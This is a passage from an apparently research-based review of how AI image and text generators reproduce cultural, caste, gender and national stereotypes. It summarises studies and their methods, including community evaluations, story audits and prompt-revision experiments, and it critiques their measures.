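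Researchers who study culture in generated images usually measure it through stand-ins such as nationality, food, clothing or festivals. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 such studies and classed only two as community-based evaluations, in which members of the culture judge the images and help decide what counts as a fault. Most of the others relied on automatic scores, often with some human ratings.

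### Judgements by people from the place

The student project in Ghana, Nigeria and India is the largest community evaluation described so far. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) is smaller but more tightly controlled. It covers five open image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, and six countries: China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The researchers asked for the same 36 subjects for each country, from houses and snacks to brides and farmers, and people with inside knowledge of a country rated edited pictures of that country only.

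The errors in the original pictures included misplaced wildlife in Kenyan scenes, safari scenery in Nigeria, wrongly styled Indian weddings, non-Korean dress in Korean pictures, and Japanese styling in Chinese ones. Someone who has never been to Nigeria could easily think the safari scenery was accurate. Pictures of the United States, the best-represented country, also had errors in food and religious rituals.

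The researchers also tried prompts that named no country. They used CLIP to turn every picture into numbers, grouped similar pictures into clusters, and compared how each country's pictures were spread across the clusters. The closest match was between pictures for the United States and pictures with no country named, at 0.892 on a measure where higher means more alike. China and Korea came next at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. This means a prompt for "a farmer" produced more or less an American farmer. The figures for the other two pairs are harder to interpret, because CLIP learned from English captions and may be poor at telling pictures of Kenya from pictures of Nigeria.

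A second experiment shows why automatic scores are a weak substitute for local reviewers. The researchers used editing models to revise generated pictures five times in a row, with instructions to make each one represent a given subject in a given country. The standard automatic score for how well a picture fits its prompt stayed flat or rose slightly, while the reviewers' ratings fell sharply. Those ratings averaged cultural accuracy with image quality, so they may have fallen partly because repeated editing made the pictures look worse. A program that looked up Wikipedia articles and asked yes-or-no questions about each picture did better than the standard score. It agreed with the reviewers on the worst of four pictures 83.7 percent of the time and on the best 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

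Kiden and colleagues held three online workshops to learn what people considered a fair test and to design one, then tried it out with evaluators from eight countries. In all, 59 people from 19 countries took part in the project. Workshop participants concluded that only members of a culture should evaluate pictures of it. The researchers then judged pictures of their own cultures and invited others from those cultures to check and add to their views. In one prompt, they asked Gemini for a birthday party in each of several countries, including Mexico, Pakistan, Switzerland and Uganda.

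This gives richer evidence than a score, but it is slow and the groups are small. The researchers disclose that they think image generators use too much energy and computing, and that some of them believe the risks outweigh the benefits. Evaluators from the same community sometimes disagreed with each other. Kiden and colleagues treat this disagreement as a finding and cite Qadri and colleagues, who argue that people continually contest and renegotiate what a good representation is. A developer deciding whether to change a product would still need some way to resolve the disagreement.

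A reviewer can also be an insider to a country without being an insider to every group in it. An upper-caste reviewer from Delhi may be no quicker than an American to notice that none of the couples in pictures of Indian weddings are Dalit. Recruiting reviewers by nationality would not solve this problem, and recruiting them at universities might not either.

Depictions of history have the same problem. An article carried by NZCity in October 2025 describes how a researcher asked OpenAI's video generator Sora to depict New Zealand between the 1700s and the 1860s. Sora showed the land before colonization as empty wilderness, portrayed Captain Cook as a calm civilizer, and put Māori at the edge of events. For people whose ancestors lived there, the empty landscape recalls an old argument for taking the land, even if it looks harmless to a tourist.

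### African subjects in aid and health pictures

Given the prompt "doctors help children in Africa", Midjourney 5.1 produced a picture with an elephant as the doctor. *The elephant in the room*, a 2024 commentary by Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues in a global health journal, uses the picture to argue that such results are predictable. For decades, Western films, tourist advertising and charity appeals have shown Africa as a place of wildlife, untouched villages and suffering children. In 2014 Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. Another Midjourney picture repeated the "white saviour" image, in which a foreign helper attends to grateful African children.

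Two pictures chosen for a commentary cannot show how often this happens. *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a close reading of pictures from Stable Diffusion, supports the general point. It reports that the pictures often associate settings outside the Global North with poverty and crime, and that they associate lighter skin with wealth.

Aid organizations have practical reasons to use generated pictures anyway. Hiring a photographer can cost thousands of dollars and requires permits, travel and the consent of the people photographed. With a generated picture of a child, there is no need to obtain consent or protect the child's identity. Alenichev and his co-authors name Amnesty International, Plan International, Charity Right and the World Health Organization among the organizations that had already used AI images. Alenichev later collected more than 100 such images from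 campaigns against hunger and sexual violence, according to DESIblitz, citing The Guardian. They included pictures of children huddled in muddy water and an African girl in a wedding dress.

It would be unfair to compare these images with an ideal photograph. In a discussion that Sadki (2026) reported, Alenichev himself argued that photographers have produced the same scenes of suffering for decades by following organizations' written briefs, so anyone who wants charities to publish their AI prompts should ask for the briefs as well. The argument does not excuse the generators, but it suggests that replacing them with photographers would leave much of the stereotype in place.

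The commentary goes further, concluding that repairing datasets and algorithms offers only short-term comfort because the real images and the history behind them remain. That seems too pessimistic about crude errors such as an elephant practising medicine, which better models can probably avoid. The argument is more persuasive about the white saviour, a stereotype that a generator can reproduce without making any technical mistake.

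Alenichev's group also tested how Midjourney v6 describes photographs of colonized people. From the 1870s, promoters in Europe and the United States exhibited people from colonized countries to paying crowds, in shows now called human zoos. For *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025), the group uploaded 100 photographs of these shows and had Midjourney write captions. They coded more than 3,800 captions for five kinds of harm, and one caption could count under several.

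The most common problem, found in 54.5 percent of captions, was cultural erasure, which meant ignoring or mislabelling people's practices. Of all captions, 41.6 percent reduced people to a type such as "tribal", 28.4 percent portrayed them as exotic or strange, and 26.8 percent described them as childlike. In 11.1 percent, the caption described people as animals or treated them as objects.

These percentages apply to photographs that exhibitors staged to demean people, so they don't show how Midjourney would caption a family snapshot from Nairobi. The coding was also strict. The researchers' definition of erasure covers the caption "two women walking" if the women are performing an important cultural practice, even though a viewer with no other information might not know that. The animal comparisons are much harder to explain away. The researchers deliberately chose photographs that were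 already widespread online, so Midjourney may have learned from these images with their original captions, as well as from modern criticism of them.

### Caste in text, images and video

Seth and colleagues provide the most careful measurement of caste in generated text. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. They chose these events because Indian families mark them with rituals specific to a religion and often a caste. Half the prompts asked for the caste of the main characters where relevant. The researchers read every story, looked up each caste in government lists, and compared the results with population figures.

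The simplest prompt asked for one story at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. Two variations showed the model its previous stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. These are the percentages of wedding stories that featured the General castes:

| State | Share of population | Single story | "Another" story | "A different" story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 84 | 39 | 42 |
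| Rajasthan | 27 | 78 | 23 | 24 |
| Tamil Nadu | 5 | 54 | 29 | 30 |
| Odisha | 15 | 51 | 15 | 18 |

By default, the stories heavily overrepresented upper castes everywhere, in Tamil Nadu by a factor of more than ten. Asking for another story reduced this bias considerably for weddings but less in other cases. For births in Uttar Pradesh, the General share fell only from 76 to 73 percent. In Odisha, Scheduled Tribes appeared in 70 percent of the stories generated when asking for a different story about a death, although they make up 22 percent of the population. Many of those stories called their characters "tribal" without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the highest share of invented caste names, at 18.2 percent.

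Religious bias was harder to change. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and every ritual, and in three of the four states they remained so however the researchers worded the prompt. Muslims make up about 14 percent of India's population but barely appeared.

Seth and colleagues explain this as a winner-takes-all effect. Suppose that 80 percent of the weddings in a model's training text are Hindu. A model that strongly favours the most likely continuation would write almost no non-Hindu weddings, rather than the 20 or so in every 100 that would match the text. They point out that Wikipedia and other common training sources contain plenty of material about Indian Muslims, so a lack of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The argument is plausible, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the proportions in the training text. If it is right, adding more Muslim weddings to the data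 would change little until they were close to a majority.

The wedding stories had one error in the opposite direction. Marriages between the broad caste groups are rare in India and still taboo in many families, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote about them often. The researchers suspect that it chose the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If a fraction *p* of people belong to a group, each of them has a 1 − *p* chance of being paired with someone outside it, so the expected share of mixed couples is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all groups. For Rajasthan this gives 63 percent. Once the researchers asked for variety, the stories came fairly close to such estimates in most states. The model seems to have been swapping caste labels in and out of a standard plot about love overcoming barriers.

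Newer models still produce stereotypes. Christopher (2025) tested GPT-5 and Sora in an investigation for MIT Technology Review, published in Italian as *OpenAI è molto popolare in India*. GPT-5 completed 105 sentences with either "Dalit" or "Brahmin" and chose the stereotyped answer in about three-quarters of them. An unbiased model would have done so in about half. GPT-5 almost never refused to complete a sentence, whereas the older GPT-4o refused many of them.

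GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit" and overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin" for the clever person, as the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* also describes. A sewage cleaner in India is far more likely to be Dalit than Brahmin, because other castes forced Dalits into that work. One could therefore defend the "Dalit" answer, unlike the "Brahmin" one, as a fact about discrimination, but a one-word completion presents it as a fact about Dalits.

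Sora's pictures showed the same associations. For "a Dalit job", it produced dark-skinned men in stained clothes, with brooms or rubbish or down a manhole, while "a Brahmin job" gave a light-skinned priest. Some of its pictures for "a Dalit behavior" showed Dalmatian dogs, presumably because the words are spelled similarly, as with the Ewe surgeon's sheep. A filter for hateful images would detect only a dog in these pictures, even though they were generated from a prompt about Dalits, whom abusers have long compared to animals.

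The Center's own article, by the researcher David Sathuluri, reports a 2026 audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. Asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three gave upper-caste surnames such as Sharma, and none gave a Dalit one. For a person doing manual scavenging, which means removing human waste by hand, Grok gave the name "Ramesh Valmiki", while Gemini and Claude gave "Kabir Verma" and "Ramesh Kumar". None refused or mentioned that the practice is illegal.

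Sathuluri also counts the generic names as a failure, because they treat a job that caste imposes on people as an ordinary occupation. A model therefore has few good answers to a fill-in-the-blank question, since a Dalit surname repeats the stereotype and a generic one hides the discrimination. Adding a sentence of context would be better than giving either name alone.

In the editing part of the audit, Sathuluri gave the models short professional texts by people who described themselves as Dalit and asked for a more polished version. Gemini deleted "Dalit" from the introduction of "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher" and changed a "Dalit doctor" to one "treating marginalized communities". Claude kept the word in one text and dropped it in another. Grok, which had given the most stereotyped surname, was the most likely to keep it. Training a model to avoid mentioning caste would reduce stereotyping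 but probably lead it to delete more of these self-descriptions.

In another test, Gemini described a successful entrepreneur named Sunita Kamble as the founder of a sustainable packaging firm that helps marginalized women. With the surname Sharma, it described the entrepreneur as the founder of a venture-backed health technology company. Her first name also changed, to Meena, and Sathuluri does not give the number of runs. These examples justify a larger audit, but they cannot show how often each model behaves this way.

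### Stereotypes in stories in ten languages

Seth and colleagues chose in advance which groups to look for. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) tried to let the stereotypes emerge from the stories. All but one of the *StereoTales* researchers work at Giskard, an AI security specialist according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). Giskard sells AI testing, so it benefits when tests find problems, but it has published the stories and code, which lets others check the results.

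Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a high income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model then wrote a story of about 200 words and made up the character's other details. With 79 possible traits, this produced 2,844 stories per model in each language, and about 650,000 across 23 models and ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand. Three language models read each story and recorded the character's traits in 19 categories, including age, religion, education and immigration status.

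The researchers then looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. They used a ratio called *lift*, which is a trait's share among characters who have another trait, divided by its share among all characters. If 3 percent of a model's characters are Jewish, but 9 percent of its rich characters are, the lift is 3. They counted an association only if its lift was at least 2 and it passed a statistical test. Lift compares a model's stories only with each other, so it can't show whether the model amplifies an association.

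Most of the 1,580 associations were harmless, such as older people being retired. To find the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate, on a five-point scale, whether associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, which counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more.

By that standard, every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Harmful associations made up 15 percent of all those found. All 23 models linked non-binary people with the arts, twelve linked Jewish people with finance, and ten linked high income with being Jewish. Larger and more capable models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7 percent on BBQ, a standard multiple-choice test of bias, but still wrote stories with harmful associations, so recognizing stereotypes in test questions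 evidently doesn't ensure that a model leaves them out of stories.

The language of the prompt affected which stereotypes appeared more than it affected how many. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The association between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, including one about immigration, although Dutch is not a Romance language like the other two. A few associations, such as that of women with administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

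Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether bias shifts towards local minorities. For each language, they listed the majority identities and protected minorities of the places where its stories tended to be set. Where the differences were statistically significant, stories usually contained fewer harmful associations about the local majority and more about local minorities. Harmful associations about Christians, however, rose in languages of mainly Christian countries. The researchers suspect that in English, for example, the models were picturing working-class Latin American immigrants who happened to be Christian.

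They conclude that models reproduce the prejudices of the culture a language evokes, rather than just carrying over English ones. That fits the data, although language and setting are hard to separate. A story in Hindi is more likely to be set in India and therefore to include different people. An English prompt that specified Delhi might produce some of the same stereotypes.

The study's main weakness is its British panel, almost 90 percent of whom were white. The researchers chose raters from one country because raters from different societies would have disagreed more, but they accept that the panel probably missed stereotypes that are obvious elsewhere. Their counts are therefore best read as minimums, especially for languages other than English. The study's ten languages also include none from sub-Saharan Africa or Southeast Asia, such as Hausa, Swahili or Indonesian.

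The models also rated the associations, and their ratings broadly matched the panel's, with a correlation of 0.62. But they rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, and those about religion, age, immigration, education and income as less harmful. This may be because developers have worked hardest on gender and race. A company that used one of these models to check another's output would tend to overlook the stereotypes that the models write most often.

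### A poor street in Lagos

rawveg, in *The Beautiful Lie of AI Images*, a 2026 blog post, asks readers to imagine the picture they would get for "a street in Lagos". There would be dust, a market, hard golden light and perhaps a yellow minibus. Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, has many streets like that. It also has office towers and quiet, expensive neighbourhoods. Whether the picture is a stereotype depends partly on what the user asked for and partly on the other pictures the generator makes.

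A single picture of a poor street can be accurate, and if the prompt was "a poor street in Lagos", the generator did not add the poverty. A single picture can still be wrong if it shows something that does not belong in the city, such as the safari scenery in *Exposing Blindspots*, or if it ignores the prompt. According to rawveg, the market and the dust remain even when the user asks for a rich, quiet or modern avenue. One such picture would be good evidence of a stereotype, because the generator has added poverty that the user ruled out. However, the post gives no counts, and the example is the blogger's own.

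For the plain prompt, the evidence has to come from many pictures, because each one might be realistic on its own. Suppose that 90 out of 100 pictures show a dusty market street, but only half of the streets in Lagos fit that description. The generator has then exaggerated the city's poverty by showing such streets 40 percentage points too often. The real share is hard to establish, because census offices count people by sex and occupation but nobody keeps a similar count of dusty streets.

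Comparing cities can help an auditor detect stereotypes. If the same generator shows a poor street in 90 of 100 pictures of Lagos but in none of 100 pictures of Chicago, which also has poor streets, it is stereotyping Lagos by using poverty to identify that city while leaving it out of the other. The comparison does not show how many of the Lagos pictures should include a poor street.

Researchers can also measure how varied the pictures are, which doesn't require outside statistics either. *Cultural flattening* means reducing a culture to a few features that appear whatever the subject of the picture. In a 2026 study described by rawveg, Liu, Janowicz and Karimi adapted a measure that ecologists use for species diversity. The score rises with the number of different kinds of picture and with how evenly they occur. Kinds that resemble each other add less to the score, so ten slightly different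 markets count for little more than one. The study found that GPT and DALL-E models kept drawing the same typical feature for a place, and that older models sometimes produced more varied pictures despite their lower quality.

The British raters in *StereoTales* answered two separate questions about each association, whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype and whether it was common in reality. Only the first determined whether it counted as harmful, so an association could count as harmful even if raters thought it was common in reality. It seems right to judge pictures of Lagos the same way, because a student who has seen a hundred accurate pictures of its poorest streets, and nothing else, will have a false idea of the city.

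Residents of Lagos could say what is missing from the images, but they might disagree. Someone who lives in a new apartment block may be tired of seeing the market, while a trader who works in the market may be glad to see it drawn properly. If developers responded to complaints by making the generator show only clean boulevards, they would replace one oversimplified picture of Lagos with another that leaves out the trader.

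## Where in the system stereotypes arise

When an image generator adds dust and a market to a street in Lagos, those details could come from several parts of the system. Its training pictures of Lagos may mostly show markets, or its text encoder may represent "Lagos" with numbers close to those for "poor". A language model may also add the market to the prompt before the image is generated. The finished picture looks much the same in each case, so auditors who examine only finished pictures cannot tell where the stereotype came from.

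To find out where stereotypes arise, a researcher has to change one part of the system and keep the rest constant. This is easy to do with prompts, but retraining a large model is expensive, so there is much better evidence about prompts than about training data.

### Training pictures and captions

The cleanest test of whether stereotypes come from the training data would be to train the same generator twice, on two image collections that differ only in, for example, how many female engineers they contain. Few university groups can afford that, so researchers have compared existing models with their training data instead.

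Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in a public collection of captioned web pictures. The collection has about 400 million pictures and is a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. Men made up about 42 percent of the people labelled and women 35 percent, with the rest unclear or mixed. For more than half of the people, the software could not assign a race. Among those it could classify, white people outnumbered Black people, the next largest group, by about four to one. Captions with crime-related words accompanied pictures of Black people 51 percent more often than their share of the collection would predict. For people who looked Middle Eastern, the figure was 206 percent.

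The researchers then tested whether gender in the training data predicts gender in generated pictures. For each of more than 2,000 words for roles, such as "sailor", they compared women's share of the training pictures whose captions contained the word with women's share of 100 pictures that Stable Diffusion made for it. A linear relationship between the two shares explained about 64 percent of the variation between words. The result was mostly similar for versions of CLIP.

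The 64 percent figure measures how well the ranking and spacing of words in the data match those in the pictures, not how much of the bias comes from the data. It would stay the same even if the generator drew women 20 percentage points less often for every word. The two Stable Diffusion versions had also learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers assumed was similar to the collection they had labelled. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

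Even so, training data seems the best explanation for why a generator draws one job as male and another as female. It is less clear why a model would exaggerate the imbalances in that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) investigated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using 62 occupations and Stable Diffusion 1.4. For example, women appeared in 25 percent of the training pictures of engineers but only 10 percent of the generated ones, an apparent amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

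Most of that depended on how people write captions, since they tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions indicated gender for 68 percent of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The word "mechanic" on its own, which is how auditors' prompts use it, therefore appears mostly with pictures of men. Among the training pictures of engineers with captions that did not mention gender, 10 percent showed women, the same share as in the pictures the model generated.

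When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. The model reproduced its data fairly closely, but the captions mentioned women largely as exceptions. A user who types "engineer" still gets fewer women than the training collection contains. The results suggest that developers could reduce the problem by rewriting captions, without finding new pictures.

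### The text encoder

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) describes itself as the first study to look inside Stable Diffusion for the origin of gender bias. It compared prompts that differed only in the words for a person's gender. This comparison shows what a gender word changes, but many stereotyped images come from prompts that contain no gender word.

*LightFair* (2025) tested this more directly by changing the encoder and leaving the image network alone. It first compared the encoder's numbers for 80 occupations with the numbers for pictures of men and women in those jobs. "CEO" was closer to the pictures of men and "nurse" to the pictures of women. The larger the difference between the two distances for a job, the more uneven the gender split in its generated pictures. *LightFair* then retrained the encoder to make the distances equal. On a score where lower means closer to equal numbers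 of men and women, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and version 2.1 from 0.85 to 0.33.

This is good evidence that the encoder's output can control the gender of the people in the pictures, but weaker evidence that the bias starts in the encoder, because the retrained encoder may have been compensating for bias that arose in the image network. The researchers found that the image network increased the bias it received from the encoder, although they checked only six occupations.

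Many newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested four open generators of this kind and four with older encoders, making ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts. The generators with language models produced more skewed results for gender, age, ethnicity and appearance combined. But the two groups also differ in their training pictures, size and developers, any of which could explain the gap.

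Park and colleagues attribute much of the bias to *system prompts*, hidden instructions for how the language model should interpret what the user typed. A researcher can test their effect by deleting them and changing nothing else. Deleting them weakened the gender associations in the encoder's numbers but barely affected the pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, average bias fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA 1.5, where the score for gender rose slightly. The hidden instructions look like a minor cause, at least in these two models.

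### The language of the prompt

Researchers can test the effect of language by translating a prompt, giving both versions to the same model with the same random static, and comparing the pictures. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with the English "doctor" and the German "Doktor". The model MultiFusion drew two almost identical portraits, except that one looked like a man and the other like a woman.

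The full test covered 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Five multilingual models (MultiFusion, AltDiffusion, MuLan, CogView4 and Lumina 2) each generated 100 pictures for each of 3,630 prompts, more than 1.8 million in total. The score is the average distance from an even split between men and women, so an occupation with 90 men in 100 pictures scores 0.40. Every model showed substantial gender skews, but their size varied by language. For example, MultiFusion's were much larger in Spanish than in French.

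Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between grammatical gender and the size of the gender skew in generated pictures. Grammar could be expected to matter because Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have masculine and feminine words for many jobs, and speakers often use the masculine one when they do not know a person's gender. But Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender, and pictures from prompts in those languages were still far from an even split between men and women. Describing the work ("a person who manages finances for others") instead of naming the job usually reduced the skew without removing it.

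Some of the lowest bias scores came from languages that a model had never properly learned. These scores are weak evidence of fairness, since the model was producing almost random pictures and sometimes needed thousands of attempts to draw 100 faces. The paper's title overstates the findings in saying that multilingual generation "magnifies" stereotypes. The researchers compared the pictures with an even split, not with labour statistics or training data, and concluded that the multilingual models were about as biased as English-only ones.

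The language of a prompt can also override the identity it names. If a user writes "a German person" in Finnish, the Finnish may influence the picture more than the requested identity does. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested this with 171 national and cultural identities, 14 languages and seven open models. They measured how similar each picture was to the average picture for the identity in the prompt, then subtracted its similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language. A negative result means the language had the stronger influence. Six of the seven models had a negative average, from -0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to -0.048 for SDXL.

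Pictures from Finnish prompts often showed snowy forests, whatever nationality the prompt named. In one Stable Diffusion model, more than 68 percent of those pictures contained trees. When Kandinsky 2.1 was prompted in Chinese, the word "blood" appeared in the descriptions of about a quarter of its pictures, although the prompts asked only for a person, a man or a woman.

AltDiffusion, the one model with a positive average, was trained on many languages. It still tended to follow the language of a prompt over its meaning in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it was not trained on. This suggests that an encoder relies on superficial features of a text when it does not understand the language well. Holtermann and colleagues found further support for this by generating images from the output of different encoder layers. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, the influence of the language was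 weak in the early layers and grew in later ones. For European languages in Kandinsky 3, it then declined from layer 20.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the products most people use. Four of the seven models in that study had no advertised support for languages other than English, whereas DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 translate the prompt before generating an image. Imagen 4 therefore responds to a Finnish prompt with a picture made from English text, and if the picture contains a snowy forest, that text may already have mentioned one.

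### What prompt revision adds

DALL-E 3 revised the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia" to include the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in a eucalyptus tree in the foreground, so an image model that draws the koala is only following the revised prompt.

Urman and colleagues built a test set called WORLDVIEW to measure what revision adds. It has 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 areas, including housing, work, religion and advertising. The researchers submitted each subject once in English without a country, then in a local language with the country named, for 31 pairings of language and place, such as French and Morocco. This made 8,960 prompts in 15 languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The researchers tested DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. They also planned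 to test xAI's system, but the company stopped returning revised prompts before they could.

Their first measure is *markedness*, which is how far the revision of a prompt about a named place departs from the revision of the same prompt with no place. A program converts both revised prompts into lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Then

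markedness = 1 − cosine similarity to the default revision.

Real lists contain many numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the default revision of "a living room" becomes (1, 0), the American one (4, 3) and the Finnish one (3, 4). Calculating the cosine similarity of two lists means multiplying their matching numbers, adding the results and dividing by the lengths of both lists. The default list has length 1 and the others have length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9). The American revision's similarity to the default is therefore 4/5 and the Finnish one's is 3/5, which gives markedness scores of 0.20 and 0.40.

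These are close to the real averages. The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom was next, at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland in Finnish had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, followed closely by places in the Middle East and North Africa. The length of the revised prompts explained almost none of the differences.

The comparison is not quite even, because the American and British prompts were in English, like the default, while the Finnish prompts differed from the default in both language and country. But language alone cannot explain the ranking, because Germany, with prompts in German, came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

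High markedness is not necessarily a fault. A living room in Finland should probably look different from one in Texas, and a system that ignored the country would be no better. The second measure, a score for cultural *flattening*, measures the problem more directly.

To calculate it, Urman and colleagues listed the words that revision had added for each place, leaving out names of countries and cities. They scored each word by how often it appeared for that place and how rarely for others. *Term prevalence* is the share of a place's added vocabulary that is distinctive, meaning that it scores above a set threshold. *Term spread* is the share of the 280 prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. Then

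flattening = (term prevalence + term spread) / 2.

Suppose revision added 1,000 different words to the prompts about a country, 180 of them distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appeared in 252 of the 280 prompts. Then prevalence is 0.18, spread is 0.90 and flattening is 0.54.

The most flattened places were Switzerland and the Nordic countries. Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image when the prompts were in Swedish, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in every system, whether the prompts were in German, French or Italian. In these places, 77 to 96 percent of the prompts received at least one of the ten words, which included "snow", "alpine" and "chalet". The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

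By this score, two of the richest parts of Europe had the worst flattening, so it is not confined to the Global South. But the ranking depends on the formula. Urman and colleagues write that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, and that they chose an ordinary average to penalize places that have only one of them, but an ordinary average does not do that. The country above scores 0.54, while a more balanced country, with prevalence of 0.40 and spread of 0.50, scores only 0.45. Multiplying the two parts and taking the square root does penalize imbalance, and it gives the country above 0.40 and the more balanced one 0.45. Switzerland and Finland had low prevalence and very high spread, so they might not come first under that formula.

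Some of the words that count towards spread are also doubtful evidence of stereotyping. The researchers removed country names but kept regional labels, so the top ten for Finland in GPT-Image include "nordic" and "scandinavian", though calling a Finnish street Nordic is hardly a stereotype. The same list contains "snowy", "winter", "pine" and "birch", which are harder to justify in prompts about advertising or politics.

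For other countries, the distinctive words are more informative than the scores. "Pyramid" is the most distinctive word for Egypt in all three systems, and DALL-E 3 also added sphinxes and papyrus. Its images of Mexico featured cacti, mariachi bands and sombreros, and those of Saudi Arabia featured desert and dunes. Repeated pyramids leave out most of modern life in a country of more than 100 million people, a more serious harm than repeated snow in images of Finland, which Finns may just find tiresome. The flattening score doesn't measure this difference, so two places with the same score can be harmed very unequally.

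The test set barely covers sub-Saharan Africa and omits Southeast Asia entirely. Cameroon, with prompts in French, is the only sub-Saharan country included, so the set lacks Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana, as well as every language native to the region, such as Hausa and Swahili. For Cameroon, Imagen 4 favoured "plantain", "tropical" and "mud". GPT-Image's list includes "loincloth", but this may be a mistranslation. The researchers had to translate many of GPT-Image's revised prompts back into English, and the original word was probably *pagne*, which in Cameroon usually means printed cotton cloth.

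### The same prompts with and without revision

The word lists show that revision adds stereotypes to prompts, but not that it causes the stereotypes in the pictures, since an image model might draw a pyramid for any prompt about Egypt. In the three commercial systems, 33 to 46 percent of the most distinctive words in descriptions of the pictures were also among the most distinctive in the revised prompts. But the same training data could have produced the stereotypes in both the prompts and the pictures.

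Urman and colleagues therefore took prompts that GPT-Image had revised and gave them, along with the originals, to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open models with no revision step. The originals already named the country. Each pair of pictures came from the same model with the same settings, so only the wording of the prompt differed. Because the model's own biases affect both pictures, the revision must have caused any consistent difference between them.

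A vision-language model then described the pictures. These are the percentages of descriptions that contained some of the words that revision made more common:

| Place and word | FLUX.2-dev, original | FLUX.2-dev, revised | SDXL, original | SDXL, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: "desert" | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia: "arid" | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |
| UK: "jack" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 39.8 | 1.8 | 17.9 |
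| UK: "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |

Revision put a British flag into more than a quarter of FLUX.2-dev's pictures of the United Kingdom that would otherwise not have had one, to judge by the descriptions. The flattening score for the United Kingdom rose by 52 percent in that model and by 34 percent in SDXL. (The published scores go as high as 1.29, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers seem to have added the two parts without halving them. The percentage changes are unaffected.)

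Markedness also rose, but this is harder to interpret. In FLUX.2-dev, the typical increase was largest for the United States, the country closest to the default under revision, while American flattening rose by only 1 percent. Revision adds detail of every kind, and two detailed pictures can differ in more ways than two plain ones, so the individual words are better evidence of stereotyping.

India was a partial exception. Both image models drew many Indian markers without revision, including bindis, dhotis and curry in FLUX.2-dev, and the rise in SDXL's markedness score could have been due to chance. Revision added different markers, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing the revision step would therefore remove some stereotypes of India but leave others.

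The experiment covered only Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, with all prompts in English. It used a single revision model, GPT-5.4 nano, chosen partly to save money, and a larger model might write fewer clichés. The two open models that generated the pictures are not the ones used in OpenAI's or Google's products. The result shows that revised prompts can cause stereotyped pictures, but not how much of the stereotyping in ChatGPT or Gemini would disappear without prompt revision.

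A smaller follow-up on Switzerland compared pictures from prompts in German, French or Italian with pictures from English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", and then with pictures from revised versions of those English prompts. Changing the language brought in miscellaneous words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while revision brought in "lederhosen" and "fondue". Both steps changed the pictures, but only revision made them recognizably more Swiss, or at least closer to a tourist's idea of Switzerland.

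### Prompts that never become pictures

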